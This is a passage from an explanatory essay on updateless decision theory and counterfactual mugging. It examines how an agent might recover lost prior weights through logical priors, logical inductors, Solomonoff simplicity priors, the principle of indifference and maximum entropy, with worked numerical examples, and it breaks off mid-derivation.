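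An argument in *Doubts about Updatelessness* helps to choose between the dates. In its example, a predictor asks for $1 if a certain bit is 0, and if the bit is 1 it pays $2 to an agent that would have paid on 0. The agent may first look at an auxiliary bit that matches the first one 75 percent of the time. Paying regardless of the auxiliary bit has an expected value of 50 cents. Paying only when the auxiliary bit is 1 is worth 62.5 cents, because when it is 0 the prize is too unlikely to justify the cost. So the agent gains by looking and updating on what it sees, but only if the predictor leaves the auxiliary bit unchanged when it imagines the case where the first bit is 0.

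The same reasoning applies to the marble. If the marble is red, Omega has to imagine the agent facing a blue one. If Omega imagines the agent with its actual evidence about the colour, the agent should use its latest probability, 0.4, and refuse. If Omega imagines the evidence that a blue marble would have produced, the agent should use its probability from before it gathered any evidence, 0.5. The agent therefore can't pick the right entry in its log without knowing what Omega holds fixed.

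### Known chances

The standard mugging avoids this difficulty because the agent still knows the coin's chance of landing heads. The coin was fair whether it landed heads or tails, so an agent that conditions on tails remains certain that it was fair. Under the philosopher David Lewis's *Principal Principle* (1980), if a person knows the chance of an event and has no other information about how it turned out, her probability for the event should equal that chance.

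An agent that has seen tails has other information, so the principle doesn't require it to give heads a probability of 1/2 now. But the principle does constrain the prior. Before learning the result, a rational agent gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the supposition that the coin is fair. An agent that still believes the coin was fair can therefore work out the missing weight from that belief.

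Whether this counts as recovery depends on what the agent believed before. A gambler who knew that the coin was fair but felt that heads was due might have given heads a probability of 0.7. Using the known chance would replace that probability with the one he should have had. An agent that had never thought about the coin has no earlier probability for this toss to recover. But if its prior obeyed Lewis's principle, it already gave heads a probability of 1/2 on the supposition that the coin was fair, and it recovers that conditional probability.

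Even an agent that is unsure of the chance can often recover the weight of heads. Suppose it initially gave equal weight to two hypotheses, that the coin was fair and that it was loaded with a 0.005 chance of heads. After tails, its probability falls to about 0.334 for the fair coin and rises to about 0.666 for the loaded one. Dividing each probability by that hypothesis's chance of tails, 0.5 or 0.995, gives equal numbers, so the agent recovers its even prior. The prior weight of heads was then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.2525, and paying was better. The method works because tails was possible on both hypotheses. If the agent had also given some weight to a two-headed coin, tails would have excluded that hypothesis, and the agent could no longer recover the weight it had given it.

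The agent also can't work out from the chance of heads how likely it was to meet Omega compared with other set-ups, such as meeting No-mega, who pays $10,000 to agents that would refuse Omega. If No-mega was half as likely as Omega, refusing Omega was slightly better, even if the agent is certain that Omega's coin was fair.

When Omega's game is the only set-up in which the policy matters, its weight scales the value of every policy equally, so solving the textbook problem requires only the coin's chances. The labelled box that might hold either Omega or No-mega was also easy, because its label stated the chance of each. But agents seldom know of any chance process that selected their circumstances, and nobody knows the chance of the lizard worlds, whose inhabitants reward agents for updating.

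### A digit of π

Nesov removed the chance in a follow-up, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of π is 8 and asks the agent for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid on an even digit.

This digit could never have been odd. If mathematical truths have chances at all, the chance of an even digit was 1, and an agent applying the Principal Principle would give the odd case no weight and refuse. An ordinary prior also starts with no weight on the odd case. The rules of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1, so a prior that assigns probability 1 to the axioms of arithmetic also assigns probability 1 to the digit being even, whether or not anyone has calculated it.

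A real reasoner who has not calculated the digit may reasonably treat odd and even as equally likely. This is *logical uncertainty*, uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts. When the reasoner calculates the digit, it finds out that one of the two cases it had been considering was impossible, whereas learning that a coin landed tails rules out a way the world might have been.

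*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives an argument for paying even so. An agent that can't yet calculate the millionth digit has to write a program that will face Omega later, with enough computing power to calculate it. The agent will keep whatever the program wins. Choosing whether the program pays when asked amounts to choosing whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The agent considers odd and even equally likely, so it accepts. But by the time the program has to pay, the digit will be as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. To pay anyway, the program needs a fixed *logical prior*, a set of weights on mathematical statements that it goes on using after it has found out which of them are false. The post calls this conclusion startling but hard to escape.

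Critics question whether the problem makes sense, because Omega has to work out what the agent would do if a mathematical truth were false. Nesov would find the step in the agent's program that calculates whether the digit is odd, replace the result with its opposite, and run the rest. One commenter asked whether the agent should also pay if Omega bases the game on whether 0 is odd, and argued that any answer to "what would you do if 1 were even?" depends on the details of Omega's own program. Nesov replied that a distant digit of π has little connection with the rest of what an agent knows, so Omega can change it without disturbing much else. Changing the fact that 1 is odd would disturb far more, but he considered this a harder case of the same problem.

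The commenter also noticed that Nesov's method may leave the agent uncertain. An agent whose calculation gives "even" might be the real one, or it might be one that Omega is running with an altered result. If it can't tell which, its present probabilities still give the odd case some weight, so it can decide to pay without looking for a lost prior.

Another way to restore the missing weight is to let Omega choose the digit's position at random, instead of asking about position 10,000 as in the original version. The agent can then ask how likely Omega was to pick a position with an odd digit, which is about one half. Nesov calls this version a perfect analogy with a coin toss.

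### Running earlier reasoning again

An agent that kept no record of its weight for the odd case may be able to compute it again. A deterministic program goes through the same steps whenever it starts from the same state and receives the same inputs, so if it gave an odd digit a probability of 0.5 after a thousand steps, it will do so again. To repeat those steps, it needs its original code, the inputs it had received by then, any random numbers it used, and the point at which to stop. Rerunning the program recovers the earlier probability, and would also work for Omega's coin if the program left the report of tails out of its inputs. People can't restart their own minds this way, so the proposals concern programs.

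The best-developed programs for this purpose are *logical inductors*, which assign probabilities to mathematical sentences and revise them as they compute for longer. An inductor treats the probability of a sentence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. It must set its prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the distant digits of π are too hard for such traders to predict, the inductor learns to give each of the ten possible values a probability of about 10 percent, so odd and even get about equal probability.

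*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, a post from 2017, describes an agent that uses one inductor in two stages. The agent first runs the inductor for a short time and uses its early probabilities to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the inductor's later probabilities as input and returns an action. The agent then runs the inductor for longer and does what the policy prescribes. In the mugging on a digit of π, the agent can't yet calculate the digit in the early stage, so it chooses a policy of paying. It then pays even though, by the later stage, it is certain that the digit is even.

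The agent still benefits from thinking longer. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) asks for a theory that pays Omega but calculates the digit when someone offers an ordinary bet on it. If the digit is equally likely to be odd or even, then at Nesov's stakes accepting such a bet without calculating is worth $4,950. Calculating first and accepting only if the digit is odd is worth $5,000, so the early stage would choose that policy.

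The workshop notes also describe how to build a logical prior. The method starts from several theories of arithmetic, such as one that adds "the billionth digit of π is even" to the usual axioms and one that adds "the billionth digit of π is odd". One of these must be inconsistent, but nobody who hasn't calculated the digit knows which. The agent samples random proofs in each theory, with probabilities that depend on their length, and discards the invalid ones. Among the valid proofs about the payoff of a given choice, the fraction that prove a particular payoff is the probability of that payoff. The agent then picks the program with the highest expected payoff across the theories. This method lets the agent include the impossible case in its calculation, but somebody must first specify the weights on the theories. In the notes, the agent inherits its logical prior from creators who couldn't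 calculate the digit.

An agent's early reasoning is also weak. *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* contrasts the digit with the coin. In simple models of the coin problem, the agent knows all of logic from the start and learns only facts about the world, so it can work out the best response to every observation in advance, and its later selves can follow the plan blindly. An agent that also learns mathematics becomes more capable over time. Its early stage can't list what to do after every theorem it might prove, so it has to hand control to a later program that it doesn't fully understand. Re-running the early stage recovers its probability for an odd digit, but the agent also relies on that stage to judge policies, and the stage may be too weak to do that.

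### Which stage to consult

Suppose a reasoner passes through three stages on its way to the digit:

| Stage | What it has worked out | Weight of an odd digit | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Almost nothing, and it has a crude guess that the digits are nearly all even | 0.005 | −$49.50 |
| Middle | Odd and even digits are about equally common | 0.5 | $4,950 |
| Late | The digit is 8 | 0 | −$100 |

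The reasoner can recover all three weights exactly by running itself again, but it still has to choose which one to use. It pays if it uses the weight from the middle stage and refuses if it uses either of the others.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* offers no principled way to find the right stage, which comes after the inductor's beliefs have become sensible and before it learns whatever the agent wants to ignore. The post calls the method "just a dirty trick". Choosing an earlier stage makes the agent willing to pay on digits that are easier to calculate, but also makes it take cruder possibilities seriously. *Predictable Exploration* considers adding more stages, so that a very early one decides which later one will choose the policy. The agent would still have to trust some first stage, and the post raises the question of how early that stage can safely be.

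The argument about the auxiliary bit suggests that the agent should update on everything that stays the same in the predictor's imagined case and then choose a policy. If Omega changes only the digit, the agent should use what it has learned about mathematics in general, including that odd and even digits are about equally common, but not the digit itself. This state of knowledge corresponds to the middle stage. *Doubts about Updatelessness* cautions that its proof uses classical probability and doesn't quite apply to logical inductors.

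The rule also assumes that Omega can change the digit and leave the rest of mathematics alone. The post describes two inductors that both know the digit is 1. The predictor pays an inductor if it would have handed over $1 had the digit been 0. To imagine that case, the predictor alters every calculation of the digit that it can find. One inductor uses an obscure method that the predictor misses, so in the imagined case it still expects a 1, hands over the $1 when asked, and earns the prize in reality. The other uses a method that the predictor alters, so it expects a 0, refuses, and earns nothing. The predictor therefore treats them differently only because they calculate the digit differently. The post concludes that the problem is unfair and that there is no clean fact about what an inductor would do if the digit were different. If so, no stage is right for every predictor, and the agent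 would have to know how this predictor alters calculations.

One participant in the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* preferred to update on all computations and remain updateless only about observations, which avoids the search for a stage. Such an agent pays when Omega uses a coin but refuses when it uses a digit. It never has a reason to avoid thinking, and the participant doubted that muggings based on mathematical facts would be common enough to matter. An agent that foresaw one could still bind itself in advance, for example by building another agent to pay. The post's author replied that the agent would have to choose this commitment before it had thought much, and might choose badly.

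The author also doubted that computations and observations can be cleanly separated. In an example from the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a safe contains some fact about the world, and the safe's combination is the solution to a mathematical problem. Someone who can't open the safe is ignorant of an ordinary fact only because she hasn't solved the problem. If she solves it and reads what is inside, she has made an observation that depended entirely on a computation.

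### The same coin every week

An agent that has settled on an old prior also has to decide how long to keep using it. Demski imagines that Omega comes back a week after the first mugging, and every week after that forever, to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 in every week for which it predicted that the agent would have paid on tails.

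Under the original prior, each payment is as worthwhile as the first. Over a hundred weeks, an agent that always pays loses $10,000 on tails and would have gained $1,000,000 on heads, so the policy has an expected value of $495,000. An updateless agent therefore never stops paying. Demski expects many people who would gladly pay once to feel foolish by the hundredth week, especially if Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin.

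Not all commenters were persuaded. One observed that the agent learns nothing relevant between visits, so repeating the mugging should be no different from raising the stakes. A person who would give Omega $10,000 at once for an even chance of $1,000,000 has no obvious reason to stop halfway through paying it in a hundred instalments. Demski later conceded that the example mainly convinces people who already share the intuition.

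The example leads to a condition that Demski calls *Eventual Learning*. Let P₀ be the agent's prior and Pₜ the beliefs it would hold at time t if it had updated on everything it had learned by then. At time t the agent chooses the policy that is best according to P_f(t), where f(t) is no later than t and increases without bound as t does. The agent may therefore be slow to use evidence, but it eventually takes every piece into account.

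Suppose f(t) is t divided by ten and rounded down, and the agent learns in the first week that the coin landed tails. For nine weeks it consults P₀ and pays, losing $900 in total. In the tenth week it consults P₁, which takes that result into account, and from then on it refuses. If Omega instead tossed a new coin every week, the agent would always consult beliefs from before the latest toss, so it would keep paying. The condition doesn't fix the length of the lag. An agent with no lag satisfies it and never pays, though Demski has a slower rate in mind. He offers the condition to show that updateless choice can conflict with learning, and doesn't insist that rational agents must obey it.

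He also describes a stricter condition. For each of the priors P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on, there must be a time after which all the agent's choices are best according to that prior. No agent can meet this condition in the repeated mugging, because paying is always best according to P₀ and refusing is always best according to P₁. An agent could meet it only if its actions in one branch eventually stopped affecting the others, and Demski leaves open which priors would guarantee that.

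Eventual Learning requires access to old priors. With the lag above, an agent at week 1,000 needs P₁₀₀, which it can't get from P₁₀₀₀ by reversing its updates. But it doesn't have to store all thousand stages. It can keep one lagging function and a log of the evidence on which it has not yet conditioned that function. Every ten weeks, it conditions the function on the next week's entries and deletes them. The agent never needs to recover a prior for Eventual Learning, because it keeps each one until f moves past it. If it wanted P₀ again after the tenth week, it couldn't recover it by reversing its updates.

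### Where records run out

Sometimes a person never had a complete prior to record. *Defeasible Conditionalization* objects that the standard rule assumes a prior probability for every hypothesis given the agent's total evidence, but real people rarely have all of these probabilities. Suppose a doctor thinks patients with one symptom have a 10 percent chance of a certain illness and patients with another symptom have a 90 percent chance, but has never formed a view about patients with both. The paper proposes that people may condition on part of their evidence, unless a fuller part supports a conflicting conclusion. A figure for both symptoms together would override the other two. Without one, neither figure rests on more of the evidence than the other, so preferring fuller evidence doesn't determine which to use.

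A perfect record of the doctor's opinions would have the same gap. Any number she puts there now is new, since she has no old one to recover. Similarly, most people who hear about the counterfactual mugging can assign the coin's outcome a probability of one half because they know its chance, but they had no opinion beforehand about how likely Omega was compared with No-mega.

An accurate record can also be too coarse to settle the choice. Suppose the agent rounded its weights to two decimal places and wrote "heads: 0.01". The true weight could have been anything from 0.005 to 0.015. A policy of paying loses about $50 on average at the lower end of that range and gains about $50 at the upper end.

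An exact record may also preserve a mistake. Suppose that before the toss a dealer who knew the coin told the agent that it was loaded, with a chance of heads of 0.005. The agent failed to take this into account and wrote "heads: 0.5". If it recovers the weight of 0.5 that it gave heads, it pays. If it applies its ur-prior to its log of evidence, which includes the dealer's warning, it gets 0.005 and refuses. The notebook is the better guide to what the agent believed, but the ur-prior is the better guide to what it should have believed, and an instruction to choose by one's prior doesn't specify which of these to use.

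Demski thinks decision problems hide this gap by assuming the prior describes the situation correctly. In an imagined dialogue, an opponent answers that an agent has nothing better to trust than its own prior. Demski replies that people often trust beliefs they don't yet have. Alice may expect Bob's opinions to be more accurate than hers because he has seen more of the evidence, and she may expect the same of her own later opinions. By contrast, an agent that consults its old notebook knows exactly what its earlier self believed, but that self had less evidence about the coin than the agent has now. The agent might follow the old weights to carry out a plan or honour a commitment, but not because they are more accurate about how the coin landed.

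## Simplicity as a source of the missing weights

An agent wouldn't need a record of its prior if it could recalculate the weights from a fixed rule. Ray Solomonoff proposed the best-known rule of this kind in the 1960s. It is an exact form of Ockham's razor that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. Conditioning on tails doesn't change the length of any description, so the agent could still calculate a weight for heads afterwards.

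The rule needs a measure of length. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare a thousand 9s in a row with a thousand random digits. A short program can print the 9s, but a program for the random digits has to contain them all. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a universal Turing machine U, an idealised computer that can run any program:

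K(x) = the smallest length(p) such that U(p) = x.

A hypothesis can also be a program, one that generates everything the agent might observe, with random bits as input if the hypothesis involves chance. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, give each hypothesis H the weight

w(H) = 2^(−K(H)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of 2^(−K) over all hypotheses and makes the weights sum to 1. A hypothesis that takes 10 bits therefore gets four times the weight of one that takes 12. The powers of 2 come from imagining someone who writes a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The chance of producing a particular 10-bit program is 2^(−10), or 1 in 1,024. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, defines the Solomonoff prior for sequences of observations in this way, adding up the chances of all the minimal programs that produce a sequence. A sequence gains weight both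 from having a short program and from having many programs.

### The cost of changing machines

A program that is short on one machine may be long on another. The *invariance theorem* limits the difference. Suppose machine V can run any program written for machine U once it has loaded a 500-bit interpreter. A hypothesis that takes n bits on U then takes at most n + 500 bits on V. The same argument works in the other direction with a different interpreter. If c is the length of the longer interpreter,

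|K_U(H) − K_V(H)| ≤ c for every hypothesis H.

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) applies the theorem to the programming languages LISP and Python, and remarks that the constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings. That is true of a string's complexity, since 500 bits are a tiny part of a billion. It isn't true of the odds between two hypotheses, which depend on the difference between their lengths:

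odds of A to B = 2^(K(B) − K(A)).

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that adding a constant to the length multiplies the weight by a constant. If a change of machine lengthens A by c bits and shortens B by c bits, the odds of A to B fall by a factor of 2^(2c). Li and Teng derive the same factor, written as 4^c, as the limit on how much a single hypothesis's weight can change.

In the standard mugging, paying is better if heads had a prior weight above 1/101, or odds of more than 1 to 100. A factor of 100 is about 6.6 bits. Suppose an agent's machine gives heads and tails even odds, and another machine differs from it by at most c bits on every hypothesis.

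| c | Largest possible change in the odds | Enough to make refusing better? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | No |
| 3 | 64 | No |
| 4 | 256 | Yes |
| 10 | About 1 million | Yes |

An interpreter for a programming language is far longer than four bits, which is half the space a computer typically uses to store one letter. The invariance theorem therefore can't guarantee that two agents with different machines will agree about paying. But 2^(2c) is only an upper limit, and the actual change is often much smaller when two worlds have nearly the same description.

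### Coins and predictors

A coin toss in a long history is one example. Suppose the coins in the agent's world have landed heads and tails in no pattern, and the simplest hypothesis is that they are fair. That hypothesis gives both results of Omega's toss the same probability, so two worlds that differ only in that result get equal shares of its weight. The odds between the two worlds can differ from even only if other hypotheses give the two results different probabilities.

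One such hypothesis is that the coins are fair except that toss number 700,000 always lands tails. Picking out one toss in a million takes about 20 bits, so on an ordinary machine this hypothesis has roughly a millionth of the weight of the simpler one without the exception. To bring the probability of heads on that toss below 1/101, it would need more than 49.5 times the weight of the simpler one. That could happen only on a machine where adding the exception made the program about six bits shorter.

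A convergence theorem that Rathmanner and Hutter present limits how often this can happen. It concerns the squared Hellinger distance between the predicted and true probabilities at each toss, which is zero when they are equal. The expected total of these distances, over any number of tosses, is at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. If the true hypothesis is that the coins are fair, and it takes 100 bits to describe, the expected total is at most 69.3. Each prediction that gives heads a probability below 1/101 adds at least 0.452 to the total, so the expected number of such predictions is at most 69.3/0.452, or about 153, even in a history of a million tosses. An agent asked to pay over a toss from the middle of a long history will therefore almost always find that heads had enough weight, although the theorem doesn't identify the exceptions.

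No similar argument gives equal weights to Omega and No-mega, who rewards agents that would refuse Omega. Their descriptions might be identical except for one "not", but whether that word belongs in Omega's description or No-mega's depends on whether the machine has a shorter code for paying or for refusing. Suppose the agent knows that the coin was fair and divides the heads side between the two predictors by description length. At Nesov's stakes, one bit is enough to change the decision:

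| Omega's description | Omega's weight | No-mega's weight | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bit shorter | 1/3 | 1/6 | $3,283 | $1,667 |
| The same length | 1/4 | 1/4 | $2,450 | $2,500 |
| One bit longer | 1/6 | 1/3 | $1,617 | $3,333 |

Switching between two machines that differ by a single bit on each hypothesis could move the same agent from the top row to the bottom one. So simplicity gives an unstable answer about the predictors, for which the agent has no known chance to use. Its answer about the coin is fairly stable, but the agent usually knows the coin's chance anyway.

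### Natural machines and long-run agreement

A defender of the rule could exclude peculiar machines. For any string, however complex, some universal machine gives it a complexity of 1. Rathmanner and Hutter call this a philosophical nuisance, because someone would have to build the machine around that string. They propose using only "natural" machines, without such biases built in. One test is whether the machine has a short interpreter on a reference machine that everyone accepts. They concede that there is no consensus on the reference machine, and that picking the most natural one would be circular. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the same criticism of a similar test, which replaces the choice of machine with the choice of reference machine. Even a successful test would leave many natural machines, and the complexities they assign could easily differ by the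 few bits that matter here.

Another defence is that the choice of machine stops mattering as evidence comes in. All Solomonoff priors give some weight to every computable sequence, and for any two of them, each gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the weight the other does. Neth explains that once the priors are adjusted to satisfy the ordinary rules of probability, their predictions therefore almost surely converge. His example is a "gruesome" machine, on which ten zeros followed by endless ones are simpler than endless zeros. An agent using this machine may expect a one after the first ten zeros, but if the zeros continue, it will come to expect more zeros.

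This defence works for long-run prediction, but it doesn't help an updateless agent, which chooses using the weights it had before seeing the evidence. Two such agents could watch a million coin tosses and agree almost exactly about the next one. But if one agent's machine started with odds of 2 to 1 for Omega over No-mega, and the other's with 1 to 2, they still use those odds when Omega asks for $100.

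Agents that do update can also be sensitive to the machine. AIXI is a theoretical agent that uses a Solomonoff-style prior both to predict and to choose actions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that when a Solomonoff prior is used to predict a deterministic computable sequence, changing the machine changes the number of errors only by a constant, but that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI, and a bad choice of machine can have drastic consequences. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a 2015 result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter that any policy can be optimal on some universal machine. So if an agent uses simplicity to decide whether to pay, its decision depends partly on the choice of machine.

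### Agents that can only approximate

No agent can calculate the exact weights, even after fixing a machine. To be sure that a 300-bit program is the shortest for some hypothesis, the agent would have to know that no shorter program generates it. Some of the shorter programs may still be running, and no general method can determine which will finish. The agent can instead stop searching after a fixed time and use the shortest program it has found, which Neth describes as a simple way to approximate the prior.

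Two agents with the same machine can then disagree because they searched for different lengths of time. Suppose one finds a 300-bit program for Omega and a 301-bit program for No-mega, so it gives Omega odds of 2 to 1 and pays. The other searches longer, finds a 299-bit program for No-mega, and refuses. An agent that wants to reproduce its earlier weights has to remember its old search limit as well as its old machine, since a better search might give it different weights.

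Approximation also weakens the argument from long-run agreement. Neth uses a construction by Hilary Putnam to show that every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. One builds the sequence by writing, at each step, the bit that the prior makes less probable given the bits so far, or a zero if both are equally probable. For a prior that treats every bit as a fair coin toss, this sequence is all zeros. An agent with that prior would still give probability one half to a one after a billion zeros, while an agent with a different computable prior might have been certain of zeros from the start. Neth concludes that agents using different approximations may never converge, and that a defender of Solomonoff's prior can't rely on both convergence and approximation.

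Good predictions are also poor evidence that an approximation is accurate about unlikely worlds. Li and Teng prove that an approximation can be very close to the ideal predictor on average and still do badly in an environment with a small prior weight. Their construction takes an opening sequence of observations to which the ideal predictor assigns a very low probability q, and replaces the N predictions after it with even odds. The average loss from this change is at most qN bits, which is about a thousandth of a bit for a thousand predictions when q is 2^(−20). A meeting with Omega is presumably an opening of this kind. An agent could have an excellent record of everyday prediction and still be badly wrong about what follows such a meeting, and it would never observe its errors about the worlds that its evidence has excluded.

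### Whether the old prior comes back

Calculating weights from description lengths recovers the lost prior only if the agent's original prior used the same rule, machine and approximation. A program built to use such a prior could meet these conditions and reproduce its old weights exactly. A person almost certainly couldn't, because people don't form their opinions by measuring the lengths of programs. A person who adopts simplicity weights after seeing tails is replacing the old prior, even if the new weights are more reasonable.

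Neth questions whether any agent could ever have had the exact Solomonoff prior. He finds it plausible that a physical agent can represent and act on only a computable prior. A referee suggested that an agent might hold the exact prior and use approximations only to calculate and report it. Neth accepts that this would avoid his dilemma if it were possible, and says that whether it is possible depends on what makes it true that an agent has a particular prior. If his doubt is right, an agent adopting the exact Solomonoff prior would always be replacing its original prior, and could recover only an approximation.

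An agent can check a proposed set of simplicity weights against the ratios that its update left unchanged. Suppose its evidence was that w₁ or w₂ is actual, its posterior is (1/3, 2/3, 0, 0), and it is considering three machines.

| Machine | Description lengths in bits | Prior weights | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 2, 1, 3 | 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 0.125 | 1/3, 2/3, 0, 0 |
| Second | 3, 2, 3, 1 | 0.125, 0.25, 0.125, 0.5 | 1/3, 2/3, 0, 0 |
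| Third | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 |

The third machine gives the wrong ratio between w₁ and w₂, so the agent knows that its prior didn't come from that machine's description lengths. The first two give the right ratio, but one makes w₃ four times as likely as w₄ and the other makes it a quarter as likely. The agent's prior may also have been (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), which gives the same posterior but doesn't come from whole-number description lengths.

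A close match would be more impressive with thousands of surviving worlds. If all the surviving ratios fitted one machine's description lengths, an agent might reasonably suspect that someone had built it to use that machine. But to infer the weights of the excluded worlds, it would have to assume that the same rule set those weights too, which the ratios between surviving worlds can't confirm.

### Lizard World

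Even if an agent has a simplicity prior and can calculate it, Demski's Lizard World example is an objection to using such a broad prior for updateless choice. Lizard World rewards agents for updating. The agent initially thought it was equally likely to be there or on Earth, and the lizards' reward also depends on what its policy prescribes on Earth. A policy of paying in the mugging on Earth is worth $4,950 by the prior, but it forfeits the lizards' reward. If that reward is worth more than $4,950, the updateless agent refuses to pay Omega, even though it can see that it is on Earth.

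A simplicity prior would give Lizard World much less than an even chance, but a large enough reward could still change the agent's choice. If Lizard World takes 20 more bits to describe than Earth, it has about a millionth of Earth's weight, so the reward has to be worth more than about $5.2 billion. A program can specify a reward that large, or vastly larger, in very few bits. The penalty for length therefore gives little protection unless the agent's utility has an upper limit. If no reward could be worth more than $1 million to the agent, a lizard world that took eight more bits to describe than Earth would be too unlikely to matter by itself.

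The description of Lizard World needn't be long, either. Demski points out that the lizards might reward policies in many worlds at once, so their program wouldn't have to single out Earth. With bounded utility, spreading the rewards over many worlds would arguably make conduct on Earth matter less. But he adds that the lizards could avoid this by rewarding only agents who reject the mugging in every world.

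Wei Dai compared the lizards to a God who rewards ordinary Bayesians for never eating apples. He suggested that a reasonable prior would give such gods a low probability from the start, and might do the same for the lizards. Demski answered that an updating agent has other protections. Evidence can lower the probability of a strange hypothesis, and people can correct the agent's estimates of what its actions are worth. Neither reduces the prior weight of Lizard World, which is the weight an updateless agent uses. He also did not expect simplicity priors to do much to exclude such worlds.

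Leike and Hutter's result gives Dai's comparison some support, since AIXI updates on everything it observes and can still follow an arbitrary policy if its machine is bad enough. Dai also doubts that priors are simply subjective, and thinks that working out what they should be is unfinished philosophical work. On that view, Lizard World shows that nobody yet knows the right prior, which is a problem for any theory that relies on one.

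The lizards and "anti-lizards", who punish whatever the lizards reward, might cancel out. Under a simplicity prior, the cancellation is exact only if the two descriptions are equally long and the stakes are the same. If the anti-lizards take one more bit to describe, they have half the weight, and half of the lizards' influence remains. On another machine the anti-lizards might be simpler, and the remaining influence would favour the opposite policy. Demski expected that, unless someone had designed the prior to avoid this, imaginary worlds would often influence an updateless agent more than its knowledge of its own world would.

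Another suggestion was to ration computing power. An agent with limited resources would do better to think about worlds that are more probable and easier to analyse than Lizard World. This might keep Lizard World from affecting its decisions in practice. But it would also change the prior the agent in effect uses, because a world it never considers influences its choice no more than a world with zero weight does.

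### False digits

Simplicity can't supply a weight for the case where the digit is odd when Omega bases the mugging on a digit of π. A program slightly longer than the correct one could print the digits of π with a 7 in place of the 8 in Nesov's example. The prior would give that program some weight as a hypothesis about what a screen might display, but the program's output wouldn't be π. An exact Solomonoff prior depends on what programs output, whether or not anyone has run them, so it gives the odd case zero weight, as any ordinary prior does. An approximation that stopped before calculating the digit could give the odd case some weight, but the agent would again have to choose where to stop.

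## Symmetry as a source of the missing weights

When Omega bases the mugging on a digit of π that is in fact 8, an exact simplicity prior gives the odd case no weight. The *principle of indifference*, which John Maynard Keynes named in 1921, can give it a weight of one half. *Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton 2008) states the principle as requiring someone with no grounds for preferring any of several outcomes to believe each to the same degree. A person who hasn't calculated the digit has no reason to expect odd rather than even. Indifference among the ten possible digits gives the same answer, since five of them are odd.

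An agent that has calculated the digit, or has seen a coin land tails, has a reason to prefer one outcome. To use the principle, it has to ask what it would have had reason to believe without that knowledge. The resulting weights replace its old prior, unless it used the same principle to form that prior.

### Equal weights for which cases

At Nesov's stakes, a weight of one half for heads is far more than the agent needs to favor paying. Suppose the prize is smaller, so a policy of paying loses $100 on tails and gains $150 on heads. Paying is then better only if heads had a weight above 0.4. Suppose also that on tails Omega may call by day or by night to ask for the money, while on heads it never calls and credits the agent's bank account directly.

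| Cases the agent lists | Weight of heads | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Heads; tails | 1/2 | $25 |
| Heads; tails by day; tails by night | 1/3 | −$16.67 |

If the agent knows nothing that favours any case on either list, the principle supports both answers. Keynes discussed the same difficulty using the example of a man who comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. Treating the three countries as equally likely gives France a probability of 1/3, but treating France and the British Isles as equally likely gives it 1/2.

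A defender could also divide heads by time of day, perhaps by when the money reaches the bank. That makes four cases and restores heads to a weight of one half. But the agent would need a reason to divide heads and tails in the same way, and the obvious reason is that it already thinks they are equally likely. If it knows that the coin was fair, it can use that chance directly and doesn't need the principle.

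Another suggestion is to divide the possibilities as finely as possible. The course notes *HPS 0628 Paradox* object that there may be no finest division, or several that give contradictory results. Omega's visit, for example, could be divided by hour, minute or second. With one heads case and k tails cases, heads gets a weight of 1/(k + 1), so dividing tails finely enough makes that weight arbitrarily small. At Nesov's original stakes, refusing becomes better only if there are more than a hundred tails cases, so the problem is less serious when the prize is large.

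*How to be indifferent* defends the principle by treating the choice between lists as part of a wider dispute about whether a body of evidence always determines a single rational set of beliefs. If it doesn't, an agent may be free to use either list, and both paying and refusing could be rational. Otherwise, one answer is correct, and the agent still has to find it. Norton holds that equal probabilities are proper only when a person's ignorance is incomplete, because they have to know enough to identify the right division.

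### The compatible prior with the greatest entropy

The principle of *maximum entropy* extends indifference to cases where the agent has partial information. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its weight. *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy* defines it as −Σ P(w) ln P(w), where a world with no weight adds nothing. Under this principle, the agent should choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what it knows. The physicist Edwin Jaynes called this distribution "maximally non-committal with regard to missing information" (quoted in Shackel and Rowbottom 2019, *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*). If the agent knows nothing, it is the even distribution.

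An agent that has kept its posterior Q knows that its prior had the form λQ + (1 − λ)R. Let H be the entropy of Q, H_R the entropy of R, and m the number of excluded worlds. A surviving world has weight λQ(w), and the logarithm of that product is ln λ + ln Q(w). The surviving worlds together therefore contribute λH − λ ln λ to the prior's entropy. The excluded worlds contribute a similar amount, so the total is

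λH + (1 − λ)H_R − λ ln λ − (1 − λ) ln(1 − λ).

R appears only in H_R, which is greatest when R is even over the excluded worlds. H_R is then ln m. With that value in place, the slope of the total as λ changes is

H − ln m − ln λ + ln(1 − λ).

The slope falls steadily as λ rises, so the total is greatest where the slope is zero. There λ/(1 − λ) = exp(H)/m, which gives

λ = exp(H) / (exp(H) + m).

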